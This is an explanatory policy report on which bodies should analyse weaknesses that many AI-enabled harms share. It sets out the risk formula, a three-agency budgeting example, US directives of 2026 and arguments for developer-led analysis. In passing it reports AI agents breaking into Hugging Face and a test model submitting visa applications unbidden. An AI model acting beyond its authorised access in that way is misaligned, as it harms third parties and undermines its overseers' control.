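# Who should be responsible for analysing cross-cutting vulnerabilities to AI-enabled harm

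## What analysing a cross-cutting vulnerability involves

A cross-cutting vulnerability is a weakness that several threats can exploit, so no single agency or company bears the whole loss from it. A help desk that resets passwords for anyone who sounds like an employee is a small example, since a thief, a foreign spy and a saboteur can all use it. Such weaknesses matter more as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads, because one general-purpose system can help with many kinds of harm by drafting a deceptive email, searching software for flaws or explaining a laboratory method. AI-enabled harm covers both harm that people cause with AI systems and harm that AI systems cause by acting outside their instructions.

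Governments mostly divide protection work by field. In the United States, separate sector agencies cover energy, health and finance. Intelligence agencies watch foreign adversaries. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, can partly see how people use and misuse their products. People who agree that somebody should combine these partial views disagree about who should do it, and they often have different work in mind.

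### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing book for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat concerns the intentions and capabilities of whoever acts, whether governments, criminals or terrorist groups. Vulnerability concerns where a system can fail, or where someone can manipulate or misuse it. It includes technical flaws, poor ways of adopting a technology, and fault lines in institutions and society. Consequence concerns how large the harm from a failure is, how long it lasts and how far it reaches. The Federation is a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project. Its partner in the work, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and also paid for the longer companion report.

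Analysts of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences ask different questions about the same event. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to break into a regional power company. A threat analyst studies what the group wants, what it could do before it had the model, and how much time and skill the model saves it between scouting the target and writing the attack code. A vulnerability analyst studies the weaknesses that let the group in, perhaps an old remote-access system and an employee who was deceived by a targeted message. A consequence analyst studies how long the power stays off, which hospitals and water plants depend on it, and whether a rival government might misread the outage. If the intruder turns out to be a foreign army, the threat analyst has to start again, but much of the vulnerability analyst's work still applies.

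US government usage is a little wider. *Definitions*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, includes natural as well as man-made threats, and defines a vulnerability as any physical feature or operational attribute that leaves something open to exploitation or susceptible to a hazard. This wider usage is useful for AI because an AI agent that exceeds its instructions may have no motive in the ordinary sense, so a definition that begins with who acts and why fits it badly.

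The three parts also appear as a formula. FEMA's *Definition of Risk* gives the common version:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

For deliberate attacks, vulnerability, threat and consequence can be defined exactly. According to the IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)*, which reprints an entry from a Department of Homeland Security glossary, analysts commonly measure vulnerability as the likelihood that an attack succeeds, given that someone attempts it. If threat is the likelihood of an attempt and consequence is the loss from a successful attack, multiplying the three gives the expected loss. For example, if a gang has a one-in-ten chance of attempting an attack in a given year and an even chance of succeeding when it tries, and the victim would lose 100 units, the expected loss is 5 units a year. A repair that halves the chance of success saves 2.5 of those units. When several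 attackers would use the same cross-cutting vulnerability, there is a separate expected loss for each attacker, and the repair lowers all of them.

The numbers are less reliable than the division into parts. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed only a looser statement, that risk is some function of the three parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the longer companion to the briefing book, treats the formula only as a heuristic, because attackers adapt and weaknesses shift as defenders respond. The gang that meets a better lock may go next door, and part of the 2.5 units would then become somebody else's loss.

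According to the Federation of American Scientists, a practical reason to concentrate on vulnerability is that it is often the part of a risk that defenders can shape most directly. Threats often come from outside, while weaknesses reflect choices that designers, operators and institutions made and can revise. Vaccination against polio, for example, sharply cut the danger without eliminating the virus. Threat and vulnerability are harder to separate when people oversee a very capable AI system poorly, because the weak oversight may be what turns the system into a threat.

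### Weaknesses that serve several harms

Weak identity checks are the clearest example of the pattern. The Federation of American Scientists considers targeted deception of people one of the vulnerabilities that AI can exploit at scale. A bank may pay out to a caller with a cloned voice, a utility may give an intruder a network password, and a laboratory supplier may ship restricted material to a fictitious customer. Better proof of identity would help all three, but a bank regulator weighing the cost would count only the reduction in fraud as a benefit.

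Shared software is another kind of weakness, because organisations may not know that they have a component in common. The malware NotPetya spread by itself across connected systems and caused disruption far beyond its original target. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. AI models are becoming another shared component. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as energy, water, transport and health care on which public safety depends. It argues that when several operators rely on the same model, one compromise at the supplier can reach all of them at once. Tools for listing the AI components in a product are still immature, so an operator may be unable to work out which components it shares and with whom.

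Thin staffing is harder to see as a vulnerability because it doesn't give attackers a way in, but it makes other failures last longer. Thapa and colleagues found that security teams often lack the expertise to recognise attacks on AI models, interpret the models' output or check suppliers, and that these gaps delay detection and weaken otherwise sound technical controls. Their finding covers critical infrastructure generally. A local water utility with a handful of technicians is presumably worse off than a national grid operator, though the review does not compare them. Training or lending staff would reduce losses from theft, sabotage and malfunction, so the benefit is hard to assign to any one agency.

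### How failures spread between systems

The harms described so far can occur side by side without spreading, but sometimes a failure in one field passes to another. Engineers have long distinguished four kinds of link between infrastructures: physical (a pump needs electricity), cyber (a control room needs a data connection), geographic (two cables run through one tunnel) and logical (a market or a rule ties two systems together). Thapa and colleagues argue that AI adds links through software that the older models do not fully capture. For example, an attacker who corrupts a forecast of electricity demand may cause a bad decision about which power stations to run. That decision could strain the network and trip protective switches, cutting power to other systems.

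AI may also change how quickly failures spread. Physical failures can spread over hours, giving operators time to respond, but automated systems can act on one another's errors before anyone has investigated the first one. Even two protective systems can amplify a disturbance that each was meant to dampen, if they respond to each other's corrections.

The review's main example is a power company that gives its control-room staff an AI assistant from an outside vendor. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources. During a stressful shift, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and a tired operator accepts it. No single component needs to break. The action changes settings or priorities in ways that strain neighbouring systems, and other automated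 tools reuse the same bad information. The company and its vendor lose time because neither is sure who should diagnose the fault. Specialists in document security, grid stability and human error would each recognise part of the problem.

The scenario is hypothetical, and evidence for this part of the subject is thin. Of the 226 sources Thapa and colleagues kept after screening, they coded 157 as bearing on new capabilities for attackers and defenders, and only 23 as bearing on spread between systems (a source could count under several headings). These counts measure what researchers have written about, not how often something happens, and the review describes the evidence on AI-driven cascades as sparse. NotPetya shows that ordinary malware can spread from one organisation to many, but nobody has shown that an AI system can pass a failure from sector to sector. An argument for joint analysis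 is therefore weaker if it depends on cascades than if it depends only on several harms exploiting the same vulnerability.

### Five tasks that debates often merge

Proposals for a body to deal with AI-enabled harm tend to describe its work with a single verb, such as "monitor" or "assess", that covers at least five tasks with different requirements.

| Task | Data | Expertise and clearance | Authority |
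|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports | Accounts of incidents and near misses from companies and agencies | Staff who can sort and compare reports; clearance for some of them | A power to require reports, or a promise that makes people willing to send them |
| Analysing threats | Intelligence on hostile actors; developers' records of misuse | Knowledge of adversaries and of AI capabilities; usually a security clearance | A legal basis for gathering and holding intelligence |
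| Analysing vulnerabilities | System designs, supplier lists, test results, estimates of loss from each field | Engineers and specialists from each field; clearance for sensitive sites | Access to private systems, by law or by consent |
| Warning | Signs of change, and a judgement of how likely harm has become | People who can judge likelihood and know who is able to act | A recognised right to alert decision-makers and to release the necessary facts |
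| Coordinating a response | The current state of the affected systems | Operational experience | Power to direct others, or enough standing that they cooperate |

Much of the analysis depends on collecting reports. A hospital and a bank attacked in the same way will describe it in different words, and unless someone has agreed common terms, nobody reading the two reports will notice the match. Companies also hesitate to describe their own failures. One remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise that information shared in good faith will not be used against whoever shares it. For exchanges between governments, the Federation of American Scientists recommends common categories for AI incidents, with separate classified and unclassified channels. Separate channels would also make sense within a single country, because most of the people who run the vulnerable systems have no security clearance.

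Analysing vulnerabilities differs from analysing threats in method as well as subject. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), written from inside the chipmaker Intel, describes both methods. The usual approach starts from a known attack and checks whether the product would allow each step of it. If the product allows every step, the attack is a real concern. Each new attack requires going through the whole product again. The paper's alternative starts from the assets worth protecting, such as training data, model parameters or outputs. Defenders record how each known weakness could affect each asset, and reuse that record whenever a new attack appears.

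Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also trace how control passes along a chain of dependence. Someone who can change a training dataset at will gains influence over the model that developers train on it, though usually less control than they have over the data itself. An analyst responsible for one stage can pass a finding to the analyst responsible for the next. Where a supplier's system is closed, they have defenders state and justify their assumptions about it. This method covers a single product, and a country has no complete inventory of its assets, but the same reasoning applies. A weakness that serves many attacks is worth studying once, starting from the weakness itself. An organisation that divides its work by attacker will tend to study the weakness several times, each time only in part.

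Warning means telling someone with the power to act, in time, that a harm is becoming likely enough to justify action. Analysts can be right about a harm and still fail to do this. The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to follow a small set of indicators, such as how long AI systems can work without help, and to tie each to a decision in advance. There is a separate dispute about how to warn well and whether analysts should be the ones to do it.

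To assess how quickly a response is coordinated, Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment. This includes the time spent checking the alert, interpreting it, escalating it, getting approval and confirming that the fix worked. By that measure, a very fast detector helps little if its alerts leave operators unsure what to do. Most of the delay may come from approvals, which better analysis cannot shorten.

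### Three agencies and one shared weakness

A small example, with invented numbers, shows why analysing vulnerabilities raises the question of who should be responsible more sharply than the other tasks do.

Three agencies, A, B and C, are each responsible for one field, and each can pay for one fix. An agency can repair a weakness found only in its own field, which averts 6 units of loss there, or a weakness shared by all three fields, which averts 4 units in each. Each agency considers only the losses in its own field, so it chooses the fix that averts 6 units there. If A paid for the shared fix instead, while B and C kept their own, the total loss averted would rise by a third, from 18 units to 24.

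| Choice | Field A | Field B | Field C | Total averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agency pays for its own fix | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| A pays for the shared fix, B and C for their own | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 |

None of the three agencies in the example is careless, but none repairs the shared weakness, because each ranks it second and has money for only one fix. Giving each agency better information about its own field would not change this, because each already has the right figure for that field.

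The result assumes that losses in different fields add up, that every fix costs the same, that one shared fix is enough for everyone, and that the fixes do not overlap. Let *s* stand for the loss that the shared fix averts in each field. One shared fix and two single-field fixes then avert 3*s* + 12 units, while three single-field fixes avert 18, so the shared fix is worth having only when *s* is greater than 2. Below 2, the agencies do best by each fixing their own field. Between 2 and 6, the shared fix averts more loss overall, but an agency that cared only about its own field would not pay for it. Above 6, even that agency would pay for it, although it would still prefer that another agency paid first. The lower limit is 6 divided by the number of agencies, so the more fields share a weakness, the smaller the benefit to each can be while the shared fix is still worthwhile overall.

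Cost can also reverse the result. If the shared fix costs as much as two ordinary ones, it displaces two of them, and the total is 12 + 6, or 18 again. At any higher price it is a bad purchase. The total also falls if the fixes overlap. Suppose that in fields B and C the agency's own fix would have averted some of the same 4 units of loss. If the overlap exceeds 3 units in each field, the total drops below 18. The figure of 4 is also an estimate, and if the true figure is less than half of that, an official who insisted on the shared fix has made things worse overall. The reason to look across fields is to find out these quantities, and sometimes the right decision will be to leave the agencies alone.

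### Who can see the sum, and who has reason to act on it

To find that the shared fix is worth 12 units, someone must have all three organisations' separate estimates, in units that can be added. Few bodies are in that position. Many institutions are still organised by sector or policy area, as the Federation of American Scientists observes, while AI risks cut across those boundaries. The difficulty predates AI. In 2010, according to the National Research Council, the Department of Homeland Security was developing a process to combine vulnerability assessments of individual sites into a more integrated picture, and had an office to coordinate risk analysis across the department.

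An agency that can see the total benefit may still have no reason to act on it. In the example, agency A gives up 2 units of protection in its own field so that B and C can gain 4 each. All three would be better off if B and C each compensated A with a little more than 1 unit. But budgets that a legislature votes for one field seldom make such a trade easy, and the head of A would have to explain the extra losses to people who care about field A. A central analyst could have all three estimates but no money to act on them, and the finance ministry, which has the money, lacks the estimates. A software supplier might be able to repair the weakness for everyone, but it bears little of the loss in any of the three fields. The analyst will need estimates from all three agencies, and someone with a budget will need to be responsible for the total across the three fields.

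## The view that existing agencies need only a coordinator

A government can leave the analysis of weaknesses with the agencies that already do it and appoint someone to compare their findings. This is the easiest proposal to try because it needs no new organisation and perhaps no new law. The United States moved in this direction in 2026 through an executive order, a presidential memorandum and a White House task force.

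### The case for leaving the work where it is

The people who know a field's weaknesses mostly work in it or supervise it. An official who oversees water utilities may know which of them run old control software, which share a maintenance contractor and which could go back to opening valves by hand. Much of that knowledge comes from inspections and years of telephone calls, and little of it is in files that a central analyst could request. A new body would have to ask the water official, and would be less able to notice a wrong answer.

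Supporters can add that AI changes the means of attack more than the target. A fraudster may use a cloned voice instead of a forged letter to get into the same bank account, but ringing the customer back on a known number can defeat both. President Trump made a similar argument in September 2026, writing that the government could look for bad uses of AI "very easily, with our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. In June he had told the attorney general to give priority to decades-old federal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud where criminals use AI to break into computers.

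Duplication is a more practical worry. Few people understand both AI models and electricity networks, and a new body would hire many of its staff away from the agencies and companies that now employ them. Companies would also have to answer the same questions twice. Officials evidently expected this problem, because Trump told agencies in both of his June directives to "deconflict" their work, which means making sure that two agencies don't unknowingly scan the same software or approach the same company.

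Another fear, which has already shaped US policy, is that a body set up to analyse will end up regulating. R&D World reports that Trump was due to sign a near-identical version of the June order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had telephoned to argue that its 90-day review of new models would slow American companies in their competition with China. The version he signed gives the government up to 30 days with a model, and only if the developer volunteers it.

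Each of these arguments has limits. Local knowledge is hard to match for a weakness inside one field, but the water official who knows about the shared contractor has no particular reason to ask whether the same firm also services hospitals. The claim that targets stay the same fits fraud well, but it fits less well where the AI system is itself the new weakness. The control-room assistant that Thapa and colleagues imagine, for example, gave attackers no way in until the power company bought it. The worry about regulation concerns powers more than analysis, since a body can study weaknesses without being able to license or delay anything. The June order is an example of how to write such a limit. It rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

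### The two directives of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about cyber security, and the part closest to cross-cutting analysis is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators.

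The clearinghouse coordinates who scans which software, finds and confirms flaws, then decides which repairs should come first and helps distribute the patches. For shared software, this is close to what was needed in the three-agency example, because whoever ranks the repairs has to weigh the losses in every field that uses the faulty component.

The order has the Treasury lead the ranking, but the Treasury's own field is finance, so it has a stake in the result. It may well be fair to hospitals, but the order contains no rule for comparing a day's lost surgery with a day's lost payments. The mandate also covers only software, so it leaves out weaknesses such as a help desk that resets passwords for a convincing caller, which can exist even where the programs are flawless. The order does a little for thinly staffed organisations by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks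 and local utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate, though a utility with no one free to operate the tools gains less from them.

A separate part of the order deals with the models themselves. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is covered after consulting others. The Commerce Department, which runs the government's civilian centre for testing AI models, has only a consulting role in designing the tests. Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

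This is threat analysis, and it measures only one kind of capability. A model that was poor at hacking but unusually good at explaining how to grow a pathogen would fall below the threshold. Officials may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate, but the White House order does not instruct them to inform the agencies that supervise hospitals or water plants, which would have to prepare for what a covered model can do.

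Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the military, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. It sets seven tasks with a deadline of 120 days, or 3 October 2026. The most relevant task here requires the defence secretary, the energy secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to form partnerships with willing companies. Officials and companies may exchange intelligence on threats, vet staff, strengthen data centres and run red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its flaws. One stated danger is malicious distillation, where an adversary trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

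Those partnerships are meant to protect American AI from theft and sabotage. They only indirectly protect people who might be harmed by someone using it. The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" also focuses on harm to AI systems. It covers recovery when a system degrades, malfunctions or loses data, so a working model that helped someone poison a reservoir would not clearly count as an incident.

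Another of the seven tasks is a joint strategy for managing AI risk, which the intelligence director, the defence secretary and the NSA director were to write in coordination with the Homeland Security, Energy and Treasury departments. These departments cover several fields, but the strategy is to set baseline practices only for national security bodies. The strategy was meant to be published, as was a set of testing methods where appropriate. The other five tasks, which include the partnerships, required no public report. A gas company or a state health department may therefore never learn whether the partnerships found a weakness that it shares.

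In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes a national security establishment that runs on AI infrastructure it does not own, did not design and cannot easily abandon. The memorandum's remedies are to buy from several suppliers and to write contracts that bar companies from switching off or altering systems that soldiers depend on. Hospitals and banks may come to depend on the same few suppliers, but they have much less bargaining power than the Pentagon, and nobody negotiates such clauses for them.

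### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, the day after the memorandum's deadline, Trump announced a government-wide coordinator, the Super Intelligence Force. MeriTalk reports that it is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Despite its name, it deals with AI in general. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), an order of 29 September had directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents.

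Jay Clayton chairs it. He became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August, and so heads ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies; he had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report of early December, still gives him both posts. The Hindustan Times names three vice chairs:

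- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal workforce

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members of the group, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. None of the four runs an agency for energy, water, health or transport. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

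*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The 120 days therefore end on 12 February 2027. POLITICO obtained the charter, and a Croatian report by N1, *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, relays its contents. The force is to find measures that would better prepare government and industry for threats to the country. Its remit covers financial services, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and the charter specifically mentions biosecurity and the water supply. The Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission help with the recommendations. Under the charter, AI companies remain ultimately responsible for the risks that their models amplify, while the government is to understand the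 changes and enforce the law.

That remit is wider than anything in the June directives. But it is a list of fields, so a committee can cover them one at a time, writing a chapter on banks and another on farms without comparing the two.

The report that the force agreed to commission from the president's science advisers has a similar difficulty. Stan lists its three areas as cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". Weak identity checks at the bank and the utility would come under cyber security, and those at the laboratory supplier under biosecurity. Two groups of advisers could each describe half of the problem and recommend separate repairs. A short chapter on weaknesses that appear in more than one area would prevent this, and nothing reported about the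 commission rules one out.

Michael's task is to build a system through which AI companies report incidents. Stan says it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safety limits). According to N1, the force's charter is to review companies' existing procedures for notifying the government, but the Hindustan Times reports that the force will examine whether the law should require companies to do so. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, but the force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

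The Justice Department followed in November with its own task force, which coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serves as its main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Prosecutors learn a good deal about weaknesses, because case files often show exactly how a criminal exploited them. But prosecutors start from an offence and an offender, so they have no case when a weakness has not yet been exploited or when no one is to blame for a malfunction.

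In early December the force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates for the companies' internal controls. The last is 31 January 2027, twelve days before the force's time runs out.

The same meeting touched on encryption, which may be the clearest example of a cross-cutting vulnerability. Banks, hospitals, power companies and armies protect their data with the same few methods of encryption, so a flaw in one method would expose all of them. AI companies had made discoveries relevant to the security of cryptography. Members of the force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government had therefore assessed a shared weakness on behalf of every field, and officials had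 told the public the result, without a new agency. This supports the view that agencies need only a coordinator, but encryption is an unusually easy case because, unlike help desks, it has a recognised community of experts, long-standing government specialists and universal agreement that it is everyone's problem.

Wiles will largely decide what happens to the force after February. Under the charter, Wiles may extend it or move its functions to another agency, according to N1 and Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, an Italian account. Neither source names an agency that would take over.

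### Who holds each of the five tasks

Setting these arrangements against the five tasks that debates tend to merge gives an uneven picture.

| Task | Who holds it in late 2026 | Whether the instruction reaches across fields |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports | Michael's system, for incidents at AI companies; the Treasury-led clearinghouse, for software flaws | Partly: AI companies are to report, but these arrangements create no matching channel for the organisations that suffer the harm |
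| Analysing threats | ODNI, for foreign AI; the NSA, for models' hacking ability; the Justice Department, for crimes | Each covers one kind of actor or capability |
| Analysing vulnerabilities | The clearinghouse, for software; sector agencies, for their own fields; the Super Intelligence Force, until February 2027 | Yes for software; otherwise only through the force |
| Warning | Companies alert the government through Michael's system | No body has the job of alerting everyone else |
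| Coordinating a response | The clearinghouse, for patches; the Justice Department, for prosecutions; the force, for recommendations | Yes for patches |

The row on vulnerabilities is the most relevant to the view that agencies need only a coordinator. Permanent bodies with staff and budgets analyse threats. For weaknesses outside software, the only body instructed to consider several fields at once may close in February.

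The gap in the warning row would show up soon after a serious incident. Suppose a developer tells Michael's office that users have found a way to make its model coach them through deceiving a help desk. Every organisation with a help desk would need a warning, but none of the published instructions makes anyone responsible for sending one.

A coordinator could fill much of the gap in vulnerability analysis with modest resources. It would draw up a common list of weaknesses, ask each agency to estimate the expected annual loss from each weakness in its field, and add up the estimates. The last step, moving money, would in Washington involve the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. The June order mainly gives its director the task of searching existing grant programmes for funds that could go towards detecting vulnerabilities with AI. He is not among the force's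 four leaders, though Wiles could presumably bring him in with a telephone call. That is an advantage of running the work from the White House, but it lasts only as long as she takes an interest.

### What the sector agencies produced when asked

The procedure just described assumes that agencies can supply usable estimates. They have tried to do so once, under President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required the lead agency for each critical infrastructure sector to assess AI risks to that sector. The first assessments reached the Department of Homeland Security by January 2024. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed them in a December 2024 report, *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. It looked for six activities that a sound assessment should include, including identifying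 risks, evaluating their severity and matching remedies to them.

No assessment fully covered all six. The agencies had identified uses of AI in their sectors, but none had measured risk by both the size of the possible harm and its likelihood.

That omission may be tolerable inside one field, where an experienced official has a feel for what is likely, but it seriously undermines comparisons between fields. Suppose three agencies each report that an attack through a shared weakness would cause 40 units of harm in their field, and the same money could pay for either a complete repair of that weakness or a single-field fix worth 6 units a year. If the chance of a successful attack in each field is one in ten a year, the shared repair averts 12 units a year and is the better purchase. At one in fifty, it averts only 2.4 units, and the single-field fix is better. A coordinator who has only the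 three harm estimates cannot tell which to choose.

Defenders of the existing agencies can fairly argue that the agencies were capable of looking for risks, and that a better coordinator would have told them how to measure what they found. The agencies had 90 days for a first attempt, and the guidance from Homeland Security had not asked for everything that the auditors later looked for. The accountability office recommended that the department improve its guidance and template, which the department agreed to do, and did not call for a new body. The argument is persuasive about the columns missing from the template. But the agencies might still have lacked good numbers to fill them, because the likelihood of a kind of attack that has not happened yet is hard for anyone to estimate, including a new central body.

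Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the duty to repeat the assessments every year. Neither of the June 2026 directives restores that duty. The Super Intelligence Force covers several of the same sectors, so its report could be the first comparison of them in three years, but it would be a single report with little to build on.

Every version of the coordinator view depends on well-staffed sector agencies that can answer the coordinator's questions. If the official who knew about the shared maintenance contractor has retired and nobody has replaced her, the coordinator has no one to ask about it. A new central body would have the same problem, since it too would rely on the agencies for information. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "gutting of agencies", together with its contradictory impulses on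 regulation and its openness to outside interests, undermines trust in its capacity to oversee AI risks. The Brennan Center is a law and policy institute that often opposes the administration, and its complaint is about the government generally.

### AI as one more sector

A 2026 proposal would designate AI as critical infrastructure under CISA. The US government recognises sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, each with a lead agency, and CISA coordinates the national effort. Designation would give AI companies a settled lead agency and a regular channel for exchanging information with government and other sectors. The proposal fits the coordinator view well because it extends an existing system. Information technology is already one of the sixteen sectors, and CISA is part of its lead department, so designating AI might be a smaller change than it sounds.

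Designation would help most with harm that passes through the AI supplier, such as a corrupted update or a long outage, which a lead agency for AI would have good reason to study. The agency would have less reason to study a bank that pays a fraudster who uses a cloned voice, because that weakness lies in the bank's procedures and the AI company may be operating normally when the fraud takes place. Adding a seventeenth sector also doesn't settle who would compare all seventeen. CISA could do it if it had the loss estimates that the sector agencies failed to produce in 2024.

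### Speed and authority

Members of Congress have mainly questioned the force's authority, durability and likely effect. MeriTalk reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but objected that nobody knew what authority the role carried or whether it would extend to safety standards and reviews of advanced models. According to the Hindustan Times, House Democrat Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation, and fellow House Democrat Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or amount to public relations.

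The reply is that a president can act at once. The force adopted a charter eleven days after Trump announced it, and seven weeks later six of the largest AI companies had given it dates for their internal controls. It brings together officials for intelligence, defence technology, consumer protection and the federal workforce, who report to different superiors and would not otherwise meet on this subject. A bill to create a permanent agency could spend years in committee, and its drafters would have to guess which tasks matter. A force that tries the work for four months might give them better evidence. On this argument, the force is a trial, and its lack of statutory power is acceptable as long as somebody records what it could not do.

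A White House task force can ask a company for a report, but it can compel one only if Congress has already given one of its members that power. It can recommend the shared repair but has no budget to pay for it, and even the tasks in the June order are subject to the funds Congress has provided. It also cannot offer a full safe harbour, because only a statute can bind both regulators and private plaintiffs.

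The lack of a safe harbour may matter more than the other omissions because of who sits on the force. One of its vice chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court for misleading consumers. The Justice Department, which prosecutes companies, has a task force whose job includes liaison. A developer that has just had a near miss must decide how much to put in writing for these agencies. The leaders' warning about late notification gives it a reason to report quickly, but its lawyers will urge it to limit what it reports. A prompt account that leaves out how the failure happened is of little use to someone looking for the same weakness elsewhere. Aviation and medicine have long faced the same conflict between learning from errors and punishing them, and organisations in those fields often separate the two functions.

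Government Executive reported after the November elections that Democrats will take control of Congress in 2027. When the 120 days end, members who share the objections of Warner, Trahan and Gottheimer will therefore be able to schedule hearings and write bills. Wiles will have to choose between extending the force and handing its tasks to an agency. Most of the obvious candidates have their own field to favour: finance for the Treasury, foreign threats for ODNI, and crime for the Justice Department. CISA has a broader remit, but it has no authority over most of the banks, hospitals and utilities whose estimates it would need. Any of these agencies could take over the force's files, but none would gain the chief of staff's ability to call the budget director.

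## The view that developers should do the analysis

Whichever agency takes over the Super Intelligence Force's files will depend on AI companies for most of what it knows about their models. Some officials conclude that the companies should do the analysis themselves, and that the government should check their work and enforce the law.

### The case for the developers

Developers usually learn what a model can do before anyone else. In early August 2026, OpenAI spent a few days internally testing Astra, an unreleased model, and found a large advance in hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded one evening that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and announced this the next day. A government centre could have run the same tests only after OpenAI gave it the model.

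Developers also see some attempts to misuse their products. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic could see the whole campaign in its own logs, whereas a bank regulator might have heard only about the attacks on banks, and a chemical safety official only about those on chemical manufacturers.

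A developer can act on what it finds without waiting for a new law. It can close an account, train a model to refuse certain requests or keep the model off the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has since cut its training systems off from the live internet, extended its monitoring to most uses of its frontier models and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required.

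Another argument for this view is cost. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that one model can help with hacking, false information and weapons, so a safeguard inside the model can reduce several harms at once. In the three-agency example, no agency would have to buy this shared fix. The company that profits from the model is an obvious candidate to pay for it.

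Scott Kupor, one of the force's vice chairs, endorsed the principle in a television interview on 12 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, he said that "the industry bears a lot of responsibility here" to make sure that its releases are safe. The White House Accord, which six companies had signed two weeks earlier, similarly states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Both statements concern a company's own products. Kupor wanted developers to test models before release and to tell the government about problems. A company could do both well without studying vulnerabilities outside its products, such as those in how a bank's help desk resets passwords.

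### What the safety frameworks assess

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which is a plan for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what the company will do about it. The work usually starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use the AI model to cause severe harm and which steps they could not manage without it. Analysts work out which capabilities the model would need to supply those steps, design tests for them and set a threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, the company has to add safeguards before going further.

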